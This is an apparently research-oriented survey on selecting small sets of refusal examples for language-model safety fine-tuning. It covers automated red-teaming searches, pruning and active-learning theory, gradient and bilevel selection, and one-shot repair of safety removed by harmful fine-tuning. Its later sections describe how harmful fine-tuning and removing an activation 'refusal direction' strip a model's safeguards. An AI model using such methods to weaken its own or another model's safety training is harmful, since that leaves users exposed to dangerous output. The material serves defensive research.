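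Automated red teaming enlarges the pool by having one model write test prompts for another. A judge model checks the responses, and the prompts that expose failures become new candidates. If the search rewards only success, it tends to find one weakness and produce endless variations on it. Diverse red teaming therefore also rewards novelty, for example with

$$r(x) = h(x)\left(1 + \beta \min_{x' \in A} \Delta(x, x')\right).$$

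Here $h(x)$ is the rate of harmful responses to prompt $x$, $A$ is the set of failures already found, and $\beta$ sets how much a prompt's difference from those failures counts. Because the novelty term multiplies the harmful rate, a novel prompt that produces no harmful responses scores zero.

Another approach searches for prompts using a grid with a row for each topic and a column for each style of request. The search stores the most effective prompt found for each cell and concentrates on cells that are still empty. The grid shows where the model is known to fail, but an empty cell may mean either that the model is safe there or that the search was too weak.

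Both approaches are limited by the models they use. The search misses any failure that the judge doesn't flag, and the distance $\Delta$ has the same problems with language and style as any other embedding. A developer can check how well the training generalizes by leaving one style of request out of the safety set and testing the model on it afterwards. If attack success barely falls on the omitted style, the model is probably also vulnerable to styles that nobody thought to collect.

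## What data pruning experiments show about budget size

In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, the most typical refusals worked better than random ones at budgets up to 150 examples and worse from 350 onward. Researchers studying data pruning had already seen a similar reversal in image classification, and they have a theory of why it happens.

Data pruning starts with a complete, labeled training set. A developer scores every example, drops part of the set and trains a new model on the rest. Unlike in active learning, the developer chooses only once and can use the labels. Most pruning scores measure difficulty, for example by how far a briefly trained model's predictions are from the correct labels. Researchers usually kept the hardest examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images in ten classes, this let them discard half the data without losing accuracy. *Beyond neural scaling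 laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed that keeping the hardest examples works only when there is plenty of data to start with.

### Easy examples when data is scarce, hard ones when it is plentiful

Their theory concerns the perceptron, a very simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A "teacher" perceptron with weights $T$ labels $P$ random inputs by the rule $y = \operatorname{sign}(T \cdot x)$, and a "student" tries to recover the teacher's $N$ weights from these examples. To rank the examples, a probe student trains briefly, reaches weights $J$ and gives each example a margin

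$$m = J \cdot (y\,x).$$

An example with a large margin lies far from the boundary on the correct side, so it is easy. Pruning keeps the fraction $f$ of examples with the smallest margins, and a new student trains on those $fP$ examples.

Which examples to keep depends on $P/N$, the number of examples per weight. Keeping the hardest examples is much better than random selection when this ratio is large, but worse than random when it is small. In that case, keeping the easiest examples is better.

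A perceptron with two inputs shows the reversal in miniature. Suppose the teacher labels a point positive if its first coordinate is above zero, and the student picks at random any boundary through the origin that classifies its training examples correctly. This is the student's average error on new points spread evenly in all directions:

| Training examples | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| One: a positive point at (2, 0.5) if easy, (0.2, 1.5) if hard | 26% | 46% |
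| Two: the same point and a negative one at (−2, 0.5) if easy, (−0.2, 1.5) if hard | 21% | 2% |

A student model can learn the boundary's rough orientation from one easy example but almost nothing from one hard example. Two hard examples on opposite sides, however, leave very little room for the boundary between them. Sorscher and colleagues explain their result similarly, saying that easy examples give coarse information about the boundary and hard ones give fine detail, which is of little use to a student that hasn't learned the basics.

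They then trained an image network on pruned subsets of CIFAR-10 and again found that keeping easy examples worked better when the initial dataset was small, while keeping hard ones worked better when it was large.

### What pruning does to the scaling curve

A model's error usually falls as a power of the amount of training data, often so slowly that going from 3% to 2% error can take ten times as many examples. Most random examples repeat what the model has already learned. Sorscher and colleagues showed that selecting hard examples could make the error fall exponentially, but only if the developer keeps a smaller fraction of the pool as the pool grows. If the fraction is fixed, the error drops quickly at first and then returns to the old power law.

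The best fraction also depends on the size of the final training set. A large final set should consist of hard examples that make up a small fraction of an enormous pool. If the final set is small, selection should favor hard examples much less strongly, according to the theory.

All this assumes an accurate ranking. If the probe student's weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues more generally that pruning by scores is unsuitable when a developer keeps 30% or less of the data. Safety budgets are usually well below that. For instance, choosing 100 examples from Pham and colleagues' pool keeps 4%.

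Practical gains on large image datasets were also smaller than the theory might suggest. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten pruning scores on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Most beat random pruning, but only a few matched training on the full set, and only when keeping about 80% of the images. Every score made class sizes more unequal, which hurt accuracy until the researchers partly rebalanced the classes. A safety developer who ranks examples by difficulty would likely see the same problem with categories of harm.

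### Opposite strategies for small and large label budgets

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, reached a similar conclusion for active learning. In their model, a share $p$ of inputs comes from an easy region and the rest from a hard one, and the learner handles the two regions separately. In their main example, the error after $m_1$ easy and $m_2$ hard examples is

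$$p\,e^{-m_1} + (1-p)\,e^{-\alpha m_2},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how slowly the learner improves on the hard region. The benefit of one more easy example is roughly $p\,e^{-m_1}$, and that of one more hard example is $\alpha(1-p)\,e^{-\alpha m_2}$. With $p = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, these are 0.8 and 0.02 at the start, so the learner should begin with easy examples. After ten random examples, about eight of them easy, the values are 0.0003 and 0.016. The switch comes after about five examples.

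If the easy region is rare, with $p$ below $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ (about 9% in this example), the learner should start with the hard region instead.

Their selection method, TypiClust, picks typical examples that differ from each other:

1. Train a model on the unlabeled images to get an embedding of each one.
2. Divide the images into as many clusters as there will be labeled examples after this round.
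3. Take the largest clusters that have no labeled example yet, and from each choose the image with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbors.

A model trained on ten labeled CIFAR-10 images chosen by TypiClust, along with the unlabeled images, reached 93.2% accuracy, an improvement of 39.4% over random selection. The older methods, including BADGE and k-center selection, did no better than random when each round added only 1 to 10 labels per class. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed either part of TypiClust, by taking a random image from each cluster or by taking the most typical images without clustering.

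Uncertainty methods fail when the budget is ten images, and better uncertainty estimates wouldn't solve the problem. A model trained on so few images can't estimate its own uncertainty well, so Hacohen and colleagues trained a second network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its much more reliable margins to choose the examples. Selecting the most uncertain images still gave poor results, even worse than the ordinary uncertainty methods.

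The difficulty in practice is knowing whether a budget is small or large. SelectAL, from *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), tries to find out by experiment, but Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, report that it gave inconsistent answers when they tried to reproduce it. Their own method changes gradually from one strategy to the other. It greedily maximizes

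$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} U(x_n)\,\max_{x' \in S} k_\sigma(x_n, x'),$$

which is facility location with each of the $N$ candidates weighted by the model's uncertainty $U$. The similarity $k_\sigma$ fades with distance at a rate set by $\sigma$. With few labels, the method corrects the model's overconfidence, which makes $U$ almost the same for every candidate and leaves only coverage. As labels accumulate, $\sigma$ shrinks to the smallest distance between two labeled examples. Each example then covers little besides itself, and the method turns into uncertainty sampling.

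The table shows the difference in average accuracy from random selection, in percentage points. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch, while the ImageNet classifiers used features from a pretrained model.

| Method | CIFAR-10, low budget | CIFAR-10, high budget | ImageNet, low budget | ImageNet, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin sampling | −0.4 | +2.5 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| k-center | −2.7 | −10 | −6.6 | −12 |
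| TypiClust | +3.7 | −0.8 | +4.9 | −9.9 |
| Uncertainty Herding | +5.5 | +3.0 | +11.2 | +2.0 |

Uncertainty Herding also came first on the other three datasets. Margin sampling did worse than random selection at the low budget only when the network was trained from scratch, which suggests that pretraining makes uncertainty useful at smaller budgets. But the researchers divided budgets into low and high by hand for each dataset, so the table doesn't show where the boundary would be for a new problem.

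### Random selection in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, which trains a language model on general requests paired with good responses, is closer to safety fine-tuning than image classification is. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested six selection methods on two large pools, OpenHermes (about 1 million examples) and WildChat (about 440,000). They chose 10,000 examples with each method and compared the results with five separate random draws. These are average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following:

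| Selection method | Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B, WildChat | Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2 7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, lowest to highest draw | 51.6–54.0 | 52.8–54.4 | 57.0–59.3 | 58.5–59.6 |
| Highest loss | 47.6 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| LESS (similar gradients to a target set) | 50.8 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| DiverseEvol (repeated k-center) | 53.5 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
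| ZIP (text that compresses poorly) | 52.9 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Longest examples in each cluster | 56.2 | 55.5 | 58.2 | 58.6 |

The remaining two methods never beat the best random draw. Across all six, a method beat the best random draw in 5 of 24 comparisons, each time by less than a point. If the methods were no better than random, we would expect about 4. Choosing from within clusters raised the highest-loss method's OpenHermes scores by 3 to 5 points, which suggests that lack of variety was a large part of why it scored poorly.

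Taking the longest examples in each cluster, a rule added later, clearly helped Llama 3 but not Qwen2. In Zhang and colleagues' safety experiments, choosing the longest responses did great harm, so a rule that improves general helpfulness may not work for refusals.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, had more success with a method called RDS+. It takes a few dozen to a few hundred examples of the target task and finds the candidates whose hidden states in the model are most similar to those of the examples. The researchers chose 10,000 candidates for each of seven tasks, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from 5.8 million.

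| Selection method | Average score, small pool | Average score, large pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

A larger pool made the highest-loss method worse, probably because there were more strange examples to select. RDS+ improved because the larger pool contained closer matches to each task.

The target examples may explain much of the difference from Xia and colleagues' results. Most of the methods that Xia and colleagues tested had no target, and LESS used only 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target. A developer who has already found prompts on which a model fails has a target, but the choice of target matters. When Ivison and colleagues used questions from a different benchmark, Arena Hard, as the target, the average score on one pool was almost as high as with examples of the tasks themselves.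 On a second pool, with a newer model, the average was 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared targeted methods with three random draws at budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples, which are closer to the size of a safety budget. Targeted selection often beat random selection at the smallest budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew. No method was best everywhere, and the ranking changed when the researchers used a different data pool. On some tasks, even the best selection didn't improve on the model before fine-tuning, a baseline that many studies leave out.

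Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, investigated why random selection does so well. They tested five difficulty scores on three question-answering datasets, keeping between 1% and 75% of the examples, and random selection was often the best method. They then grouped the pool into clusters and measured how much each selection's distribution over the clusters differed from the pool's. Random selection always matched the pool most closely, and accuracy tended to be lower when the difference was larger (correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). Part of that correlation may reflect budget size, since a small sample matches the pool less closely and also trains a worse model.

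Another method made as many clusters as the budget allowed and drew one example from each. On single-subject datasets, this did about as well as random selection. On a very mixed pool, it beat every other method at small budgets, because a small random draw from such a pool can easily be unbalanced.

Some papers report gains from new selection methods. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) achieved lower test loss than random selection with 8,192 examples, although the gain was small when the pool and the target came from the same dataset. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports scores 1% to 3% above the best competing method with 10,000 examples. On an average score of 50, a 3% gain would be 1.5 points, which is less than the 2.4-point gap between Xia and colleagues' best and worst random draws for Llama 3 on OpenHermes.

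### The cost of selection

A selection method has to score the whole pool, while training uses only the chosen part. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, therefore replaced the usual limit on the number of examples with a limit on total compute:

$$C_{\text{train}}(S) + \sum_{x \in P} C_{\text{score}}(x) \le K .$$

Comparing texts by the words they share takes almost no compute, and running a small embedding model takes little. Scoring an example by its loss takes one forward pass, in which the model reads the text once. Computing its gradient takes as much compute as about three forward passes, the same as training on it once. Three rounds of training on 700 examples from a pool of 40,000 would take the equivalent of about 6,300 forward passes. Scoring the whole pool with the same model would take 40,000 by loss and 120,000 by gradient, or 19 times the compute used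 for training.

Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that scoring examples by loss or gradient was almost never the best use of compute. They estimate that scoring by loss is worth the compute when the trained model is at least 5 times the size of the scoring model, and scoring by gradient when it is at least 10 times the size. Developers can also make up for the compute spent on scoring by reusing the scores for several tasks. RDS+ needs only forward passes, but Ivison and colleagues found that it was worth the compute only when selecting about 326,000 examples or more.

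These results matter less for safety fine-tuning if expert time is the scarce resource. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, 100 refusals balanced across categories worked about as well as 135 random examples. If each written refusal costs \$5, the selection saves \$175, so it is worth doing if scoring the pool costs less than that. If a model writes the refusals for a fraction of a cent each, adding 35 random examples would be cheaper, as long as they don't increase over-refusal too much.

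Some methods are too slow to be worth using. Xia and colleagues needed 5 to 7 days on eight A100 graphics processors to run DiverseEvol on their large pools. They gave up on another method, NUGGETS, because it would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 A100s.

### What "small" means for a model with safety training

None of these experiments measured harmful responses, so any advice they offer for safety fine-tuning is an extrapolation. Balancing categories seems likely to help there too, since it helped in the refusal experiments. The hardest examples in a large pool of safety data may also be mostly noise.

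The rule about starting with easy examples is less likely to apply to a chat model with safety training, which has already been trained on many refusals of obvious requests. The CIFAR-10 networks behind the rule started with no information about the classes. Suppose the learner in Hacohen and colleagues' example had already learned the equivalent of five easy examples. Another easy one would be worth about 0.005 and a hard one still 0.02, so the first new example should be hard, however small the budget. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that prompts a model answers harmfully make better training data than prompts it already refuses. Pretraining had a similar effect in Sorscher and colleagues' image experiments, where a pretrained model fine-tuned on 10% of CIFAR-10 matched one fine-tuned on all of it, so 5,000 images were already plenty for that model.

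Matching the pool's distribution also makes less sense when the model already handles much of the pool. For example, a selection that mirrored Gupta and colleagues' sample would use about half the budget on prompts that never got a harmful response.

Safety training is uneven, however. A model may refuse nearly every direct harmful request in English and still comply with simple ones in another language, so the same budget can be large for the first kind of request and small for the second. Before choosing examples, a developer can test the model on a few typical prompts of each kind. If the model complies with them, typical refusals are the sensible place to start; otherwise, the budget should go to harder variations.

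Hard refusals also cover only one side of the boundary. In the two-input example above, the second hard point helped so much because it lay just across the boundary from the first. The equivalent in a safety set is a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, paired with a helpful answer. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the hardest-half training sets needed such examples to limit over-refusal.

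### A fair comparison with random selection

A single random draw is a poor baseline because its score depends partly on luck. The five draws for Llama 3 on OpenHermes had a mean score of 53.0 and a standard deviation of 0.9. With so few draws, one run of a new method would have to score about 2.8 points above the mean to rule out chance at the 95% level. Only the rule that took the longest examples in each cluster scored that high. Even a method that always picks the same examples needs several training runs.

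The random examples should also come from the same filtered pool, or the test will credit the ranking with the benefit of the filter.

Some methods favor long examples, so a fair test also compares sets with the same total number of tokens. The number of training steps matters too. Sorscher and colleagues found that pruned sets often gave better results with extra training passes. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) fixes the total number of training steps and chooses both the subset's size and its contents.

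The comparison should also account for the cost of selection, including any preliminary training and the judge models that score responses. One way to do this is to spend the same amount on extra examples for the random baseline.

Finally, the test should include kinds of harm that were absent from both the candidate pool and any target examples. A method that picks examples similar to known failures has an advantage when tested on those failures, but it may have none against a new style of attack. Researchers should also measure over-refusal and capability on the same models.

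## Choosing by gradients and internal representations

Choosing examples by similarity assumes that examples with similar text or hidden states will have similar effects in training. Gradients give a more direct estimate of those effects. They also have a sign, so unlike the information matrix, they show whether an example pushes the model toward refusing or complying.

### The effect of one training step

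Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on training example $i$. It points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so a training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta g_i$. If $g_j$ is the gradient for a target example $j$, the loss on the target changes by about

$$\ell_j(\theta - \eta g_i) - \ell_j(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j .$$

Training on example $i$ should help with the target when the dot product is positive and hurt when it is negative. Suppose the target is a refusal that the model currently fails to give, its gradient is (1, 0.5), and the learning rate is 0.1. Training on a candidate with gradient (0.8, 0.2) lowers the target loss by about 0.09, while training on one with gradient (−0.6, 0.4) raises it by about 0.04.

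The estimate assumes the loss is linear near the current parameters, so it is reliable only for small steps. It also requires a response for every candidate. A developer whose budget pays for writing refusals can pair each prompt with the same standard refusal and compute the gradients from those pairs.

### LESS

The best-known method of this kind comes from Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*. It needs a few examples of the target behavior and works as follows:

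1. Train the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, and save a copy after each pass.
2. For each saved copy, compute every candidate's gradient and convert it into the update that Adam would make. Adam is the usual optimizer for language models, and it rescales each parameter's step according to past gradients.
3. Multiply each result by a random matrix of 1s and −1s. This shortens it to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the dot products.
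4. Compare each candidate with the target examples, and keep those with the highest scores.

If the target examples fall into groups, such as languages or types of harm, the score is

$$\text{score}(i) = \max_{j}\ \sum_{t=1}^{4} \eta_t \cos\big(\bar g_{j,t},\, u_{i,t}\big),$$

where $\bar g_{j,t}$ is the average gradient of group $j$ for saved copy $t$, $u_{i,t}$ is the candidate's Adam update and $\eta_t$ is the average learning rate during that pass.

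The method uses cosine similarity instead of the dot product because the dot product favored short responses. A response's gradient is an average over its tokens, and averages over many tokens tend to be smaller. Selecting with the dot product gave much worse results.

In tests with three models and three benchmarks, LESS selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instructions for training. It beat random selection in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the full pool in five. Its choices also depended on more than surface resemblance. When the target was a question in Bengali about a passage, two simpler methods picked Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, while LESS picked an English example of the same task. This could be useful for multilingual safety data, because gradients can indicate whether training on an English refusal would also help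 in Bengali.

The preliminary training in step 1 was essential. With it, the average score was 49.3. Without it, using gradients from the original Llama 2 7B, the score was 46.2, almost the same as the 46.0 for random selection. Gradients from the chat version, which had already had instruction and safety training, also gave only 46.2.

Nayak and colleagues tested how well gradients predict the effect of training. They sorted a pool of examples into ten groups by distance from the target examples and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. With LESS gradients, closer groups reliably produced a lower loss on the target examples. With embeddings or hidden states, distance was a poor predictor of the loss. But a lower loss didn't always mean better performance. The closest group by embedding scored higher than the closest group by gradient on four of five tasks.

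They also found that the last step of LESS, taking the candidates with the highest scores, did consistently worse than other ways of using the same gradients, perhaps because those candidates all resembled a few of the target examples. At small budgets, it usually worked better to cycle through the target examples and pick the closest remaining candidate for each. A developer with 20 known failures and a budget of 100 examples would then get five for each failure.

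### Matching a combined gradient

LESS scores candidates separately, so two copies of one refusal get the same score, as though the second would help as much as the first. Gradient matching scores the set as a whole. It looks for at most $k$ examples, with weights $w_i$, whose combined gradient is close to a target gradient $g^*$:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ \Big\| \sum_i w_i g_i - g^* \Big\|^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero weights.}$$

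An exact solution is impractical for a large pool, so researchers use a greedy method called orthogonal matching pursuit. *PICore* (2025) describes its steps as implemented in GradMatch, an earlier coreset method:

1. Start with the whole target gradient as the residual, the part still to be matched.
2. Add the candidate whose gradient has the largest dot product with the residual.
3. Recompute the weights of all the chosen examples to fit the target as closely as possible.
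4. Subtract their weighted sum from the target to get the new residual, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The three refusal examples from the discussion of optimal design show why this avoids duplicates. Suppose now that $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.9, 0.1)$ are the gradients of two lock-picking refusals, $c = (0, 0.6)$ is the gradient of a prescription-forgery refusal, and the target is (0.6, 0.4).

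| Candidate | Dot product with the target | Dot product with the residual after choosing $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.60 | (chosen) |
| $b$ | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| $c$ | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Ranking by the first column selects both lock-picking refusals, $a$ and $b$. Matching pursuit selects $a$ with a weight of 0.6, which leaves a residual of (0, 0.4), and then selects $c$. A combination of $a$ and $c$ matches the target exactly, while the best combination of $a$ and $b$ misses it by 0.33, nearly half the target's length.

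The weights must not be negative, because a negative weight trains the model away from a correct refusal. Without that rule, $a$ and $b$ could also match the target exactly, with weights of −3 and 4. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) warns that unrestricted matching tends to produce weights that cancel like this when many examples have similar gradients.

GradMatch chooses examples whose combined gradient matches the average gradient of the whole pool, so training on them approximates training on everything. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) points out that this improves performance on new data only indirectly. In a safety pool full of easy refusals, the average gradient would mostly reflect those refusals. The average gradient of known failures is a better target, and *GRACE* (2026) uses something similar to pick forget sets for unlearning.

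Matching gradients well doesn't guarantee better training. *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023) used matching pursuit to pick which examples in each small batch to train on, with disappointing results. The method relied on last-layer gradients, which take little computation but leave out most of the network.

### Bilevel selection

Another approach is to learn the example weights from their effect on the trained model, as SEAL does. Researchers call this bilevel selection because one optimization problem is nested inside another.

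Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, used it to choose safety data that would hold up when someone later fine-tunes the model on harmful examples. Their objective is

$$\min_{w}\ f\big(\theta^*(w) - \alpha \nabla h(\theta^*(w))\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \gamma_i(w)\, \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

The right-hand part trains the model on examples $z_i$ with weights $\gamma_i$ that add up to 1. The left-hand part then takes a small step that makes harmful responses more likely, as later harmful fine-tuning would, and measures the loss $f$ on safe responses to the same prompts. The researchers used 200 prompts, each with a safe and a harmful response.

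Training the model fully after every change to the example weights would take too long, so Pharmacist approximates full training with a single gradient step. Raising the weight of example $i$ then changes the validation loss by about $-\eta\, g_i \cdot g_{\text{val}}$, where $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of that loss. This is the same dot product as before, so in practice the method is close to gradient similarity and still gives near-copies nearly equal weights.

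Liu, Mu and colleagues took a Llama 2 7B model that had no earlier safety training and trained it on about half of each of two safety datasets. They then fine-tuned it on math problems mixed with 0% to 30% harmful examples. The table shows the share of unsafe responses, averaged over the five mixtures.

| Safety data | BeaverTails (5,000 of 11,604) | RepNoise-Refusal (2,500 of 5,018) |
|---|---|---|
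| Full dataset | 62.1% | 25.9% |
| Random | 65.1% | 29.5% |
| TaskVary | 76.7% | 29.3% |
| Pharmacist | 61.6% | 25.9% |

Pharmacist matched the full dataset with half the examples and beat random selection by about 3.5 points. It also beat random selection by 1 to 4 points on two other models and with four other safety training methods. TaskVary, Hsiung and colleagues' rule of choosing the safety examples least like the later task, did far worse than random selection on BeaverTails. That dataset is noisy, and the examples least like mathematics problems may include many poor ones.

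Pharmacist's gain over random selection is about as large as the changes caused by its settings. As the step size $\alpha$ varied from 0 to 5, the share of unsafe responses ranged from 61.3% to 66.3% with no clear pattern, and three of the six values gave worse results than random selection. The main experiments used the best of the six.

Selection took 3.87 hours. Training took 3.01 hours on all of BeaverTails and 1.29 hours on the selected examples. A developer would have to use the same selection in three training runs to save time compared with training on the full dataset. With RepNoise, a slower training method, the selection would save time after one run.

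### Bilevel selection for medical advice

In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied SEAL's approach to answers for patients. In one of SEAL's own settings, they found that the top 5% of examples received 42% of the total weight, which left the others with weights too small to rank reliably. They added a penalty for uneven weights, which reduced the top 5%'s share to 13%.

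The candidate pool had 25,000 medical answers. A language model had rewritten 20,000 to be safer, and the other 5,000 were original answers rated high-risk. Another 25,000 rewritten answers, which clinicians had reviewed, guided the selection. Each method kept 80% of the pool, so a perfect filter could have removed every risky answer. The safe rate below is the share of responses that a judge model rated safe for patients, and the health score measures the quality of medical answers.

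| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B: safe rate | Llama 3.1 8B: health score | Qwen3 8B: safe rate | Qwen3 8B: health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 57.3% | 15.1 | 79.8% | 30.8 |
| Random 80% | 62.9% | 14.6 | 81.8% | 31.2 |
| LESS | 63.1% | 16.5 | 82.0% | 31.3 |
| SEAL | 64.7% | 18.9 | 82.6% | 31.3 |
| SEAL with the penalty | 69.3% | 19.0 | 85.6% | 31.8 |

The penalized version was the safest on both models, but one comparison suggests that the results are very noisy. On Llama, training on a random 80% of the pool gave a safe rate 5.6 points higher than training on the full pool, although both contain about the same proportion of risky answers. That gap is larger than the penalized version's 4.6-point lead over SEAL, and the researchers used only one random seed.

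The amount of safety data mattered much more than how it was selected. Shi, Yang and colleagues combined the clinician-reviewed and selected answers, then mixed them with 50,000 unscreened ones. As the share of training drawn from the safer answers rose from 0% to 100%, Llama's safe rate rose from 38.0% to 74.7%, but the health score peaked at an even mix.

The way SEAL and the penalized version update example weights also limits their use for small safety sets. In the medical study's approximation, a candidate's weight falls in proportion to its loss under a model that is training on the safe examples at the same time. Candidates that resemble what a safer model would write therefore end up with the highest weights. This is a reasonable way to filter out risky answers, but it also lowers the weight of correct refusals with high loss, which may be the most useful ones to train on.

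### Recovering refusals with one example

*Safety at One Shot*, which Zhang, He and colleagues published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, applies bilevel selection with a budget of one example. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmful examples, then looked for the single refusal that would best repair the damage to the models' safety.

The candidates were 256 harmful requests from 11 categories, with refusals written by Llama 2 7B Chat. Let $\theta_0$ be the original model, $\theta^*$ the damaged one and $\theta(w)$ the result of training $\theta^*$ on the chosen example. Apart from a small stabilizing term, the selection minimizes

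$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{harm}}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta(w)}\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{task}}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta^*} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta(w)}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is a model's distribution over responses and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The first term is small if the repaired model treats harmful prompts as the original did. The second is small if it keeps what it learned from ordinary task data.

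The winning example paired a question about bypassing security checks with a two-sentence refusal. The researchers trained on it for ten passes and measured attack success on 330 harmful prompts.

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
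| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 needed ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning interface doesn't accept fewer. Recovery was almost as good after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, with final rates of 0.0% on Llama 3, 17.0% on Mistral and 10.6% on Qwen2.5.

The repair reduced capability very little. After the three 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the middle of the table were fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, repairing them lowered their task scores by at most 0.3 points. Adding more safety examples improved safety only slightly and noticeably lowered task scores. However, none of the measures tested over-refusal, which ten passes over one refusal could plausibly increase.

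To explain the result, Zhang, He and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the gradients of refusal examples for each of the model's weight matrices. This method splits a matrix into separate directions and gives the strength of each as a singular value. Most of the singular values were close to zero. The strongest 20 directions accounted for 86% of the total squared strength on Llama 2 and 92% to 95% on the other three open models. Adding just those 20 directions to a damaged model's weights, with no further training, restored its safety. When the researchers scaled this correction beyond about 1.2 times its normal size, the model began to refuse harmless requests.

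The concentration alone is weak evidence that refusals are special. Each token adds only one direction to a weight matrix's gradient, so any short example tends to have a concentrated gradient. The researchers also made a more informative comparison, between the main directions from single refusals and those from the average gradient of all the candidates. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), three general refusals scored between 0.75 and 0.94 across the four models, so one refusal seems to push the model in much the same directions as the whole set.

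### Does the choice of refusal matter?

If refusals share a few directions, almost any clear refusal should work. Zhang, He and colleagues tested this by repairing Llama 2 with one refusal from each category. Three general refusals cut the damaged model's attack success rate from 95.2% to between 0.0% and 0.3%. Refusals about specific harms left it between 0.6% (illegal activity) and 16.4% (malware), averaging 7.4%.

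With a budget of one example, the choice mattered, but even the worst choice undid more than four-fifths of the damage. A developer could get nearly all the benefit by writing a general refusal, without computing any gradients. The wording mattered even less. Examples selected from three other safety datasets, or with refusals written by four other models, brought Llama 2 and Llama 3 to 0.9% or below. In one of these examples, the model responds to a vague request for "something bad" by saying it doesn't understand.

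It is important that the examples are clear, since random examples from the noisy BeaverTails dataset made Llama 3 less safe in the DataRx experiments. A single example may also not be enough, because recovery in *When Safety Routing Breaks* took 10 to 50 examples.

### Restoring a behavior and teaching a distinction

The Mistral result shows a limit to this kind of repair. One refusal example removed all the harm that fine-tuning had added, but the model still answered about 54 of the 330 harmful prompts, compared with about 78 before that fine-tuning. Qwen2.5 also ended close to its level before fine-tuning. A single example seems to restore refusals a model has already learned, but has only a modest effect on the gaps in its original training.

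Arditi and colleagues' 2024 research on models' internal activity helps explain why. They reported that a single direction in this activity controls whether a model refuses. They found it by subtracting the model's average activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Removing the direction suppressed refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. The directions in *Safety at One Shot* describe changes to weights rather than activity, but both results suggest that refusal depends on a small part of the model.

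In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal while leaving responses to harmless prompts unchanged. They found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Some directions were also independent, meaning that changing the model's activity along one didn't affect the other. Directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can mix them.

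Different kinds of refusal have different directions too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The cosine similarity between their directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost unrelated. Yet pushing the model along any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

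So a model can have several refusal directions and still behave as if a single dial controlled how readily it refuses. Restoring lost refusals mostly means turning the dial back, which one example can do. Turning it further doesn't teach the model which requests to refuse. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, models trained only on refusals declined most harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

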